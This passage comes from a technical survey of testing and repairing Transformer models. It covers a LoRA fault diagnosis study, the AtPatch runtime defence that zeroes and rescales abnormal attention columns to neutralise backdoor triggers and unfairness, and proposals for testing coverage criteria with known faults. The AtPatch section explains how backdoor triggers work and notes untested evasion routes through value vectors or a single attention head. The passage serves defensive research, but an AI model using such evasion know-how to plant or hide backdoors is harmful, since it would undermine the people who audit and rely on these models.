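One fault that it diagnosed fully involved LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. The program had merged the query, key and value projections into a new layer, but LoRA was still attached to the old ones, so fine-tuning had no effect on the output. If a tester had used LoRA for adversarial training, the model's robustness would not have changed, and the tester might have concluded that adversarial training didn't work.

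In a study with 21 participants, people chose the correct repair 57.1% of the time without the tool and 83.3% with it. In three of the four test scenarios, the tool named the right component but the wrong root cause. In those three, people still chose the correct repair 79% of the time with the tool, compared with 53% without it. The study had no scenario in which the tool named the wrong component, so it doesn't show how much that kind of error would mislead people.

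### Correcting excessive attention while the model runs

*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies two defects that a model can learn even when its code is correct. The first is a backdoor, where an attacker alters the training data so that a trigger, such as a small mark on an image, causes a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The second is unfairness, where changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes the prediction.

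Each column of an attention map contains the weights that all the tokens give to one token. In a vision Transformer with a backdoor, the trigger's columns had an average weight of 0.71. Weng and colleagues took 100 images on which the backdoor worked and set the trigger's columns to zero. The backdoor then worked on only three of the images. When they instead set other columns to zero, one at a time, it worked on an average of 99.3 images.

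AtPatch uses this pattern to correct the model during each run:

1. It averages the attention maps of all the heads in a layer.
2. A small detector network estimates the probability that each column is abnormal and flags any column above 0.1.
3. AtPatch replaces the flagged columns with averages from normal inputs.
4. It rescales the other weights so that each row still sums to one.

For example, suppose a row is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the middle column is abnormal, with a normal value of 0.2. The other two weights must sum to 0.8 instead of 0.3, so AtPatch multiplies each by 8/3. The new row is about (0.27, 0.20, 0.53). If the detector flags nothing, AtPatch leaves the attention map unchanged.

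Across nine combinations of image dataset and backdoor, AtPatch reduced the attack success rate from 98.8% to 0.46%, while average accuracy fell from 88.92% to 88.85%. On seven fairness tests with tabular data, the share of predictions that changed with the protected attribute fell from 9.93% to 0.04%. Without rescaling, one backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked 22.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

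The detector wrongly flagged 2% to 10% of normal attention maps in six of the harder cases. It added 0.1 milliseconds to a normal run of 0.5 milliseconds, and corrections raised the added time to 0.8 milliseconds.

AtPatch's detector learns from examples of the defect. For backdoors, AtPatch first has to reconstruct the likely trigger, and a new kind of trigger requires retraining. Weng and colleagues didn't test attackers who design a trigger to avoid detection. Such attackers could try to use the value vectors instead, or a single head. If one head out of 12 gives a token a weight of 0.99 and the others give it almost none, the average across heads is only about 0.08.

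They also didn't test adversarial patches or coding mistakes. AtPatch might detect Attention-Fool, which draws attention to one token, but it would have little to correct in an attack that barely changes the attention map. AtPatch also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the backdoor returns if someone runs the model without it.

### Using known faults to test the testing tools

A researcher could use known faults to check whether a coverage criterion identifies useful tests. They would create many test suites of the same size, measure each suite's coverage on the original model, and count how many attention mutants it kills. If suites with higher coverage don't kill more mutants, the criterion is a poor guide to finding coding mistakes.

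In ordinary software, a test can catch a new fault without adding coverage. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) found that 49% of the tests that killed a mutant no other test had killed added no line coverage. The same could happen with the padding test above. Running one text twice with different amounts of padding should add no attention coverage on the original model, because its mask works, but it exposes the faulty mask.

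Testing a search tool requires known failures. A backdoor provides them, because the researcher knows which trigger changes the label. If the perturbation budget allows the trigger, a gradient attack or concolic tester that finds no failure has missed at least one, and a verifier that reports the input as safe is wrong. Removing the division by √d from a trained model would make a good second test for gradient attacks. A tester could find some failing inputs with a search that doesn't use gradients, then check how many of them the gradient attack also breaks.

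No published study appears to have done either experiment for attention. Ren and colleagues judged coverage criteria with altered texts, not with faults in the code. DEFault-bench now supplies suitable mutants, but they were used to train and evaluate a diagnostic tool. Each mutant was counted as killed or not by comparing average performance on a fixed test set. To compare test suites, a researcher would have to record which individual inputs expose each mutant.
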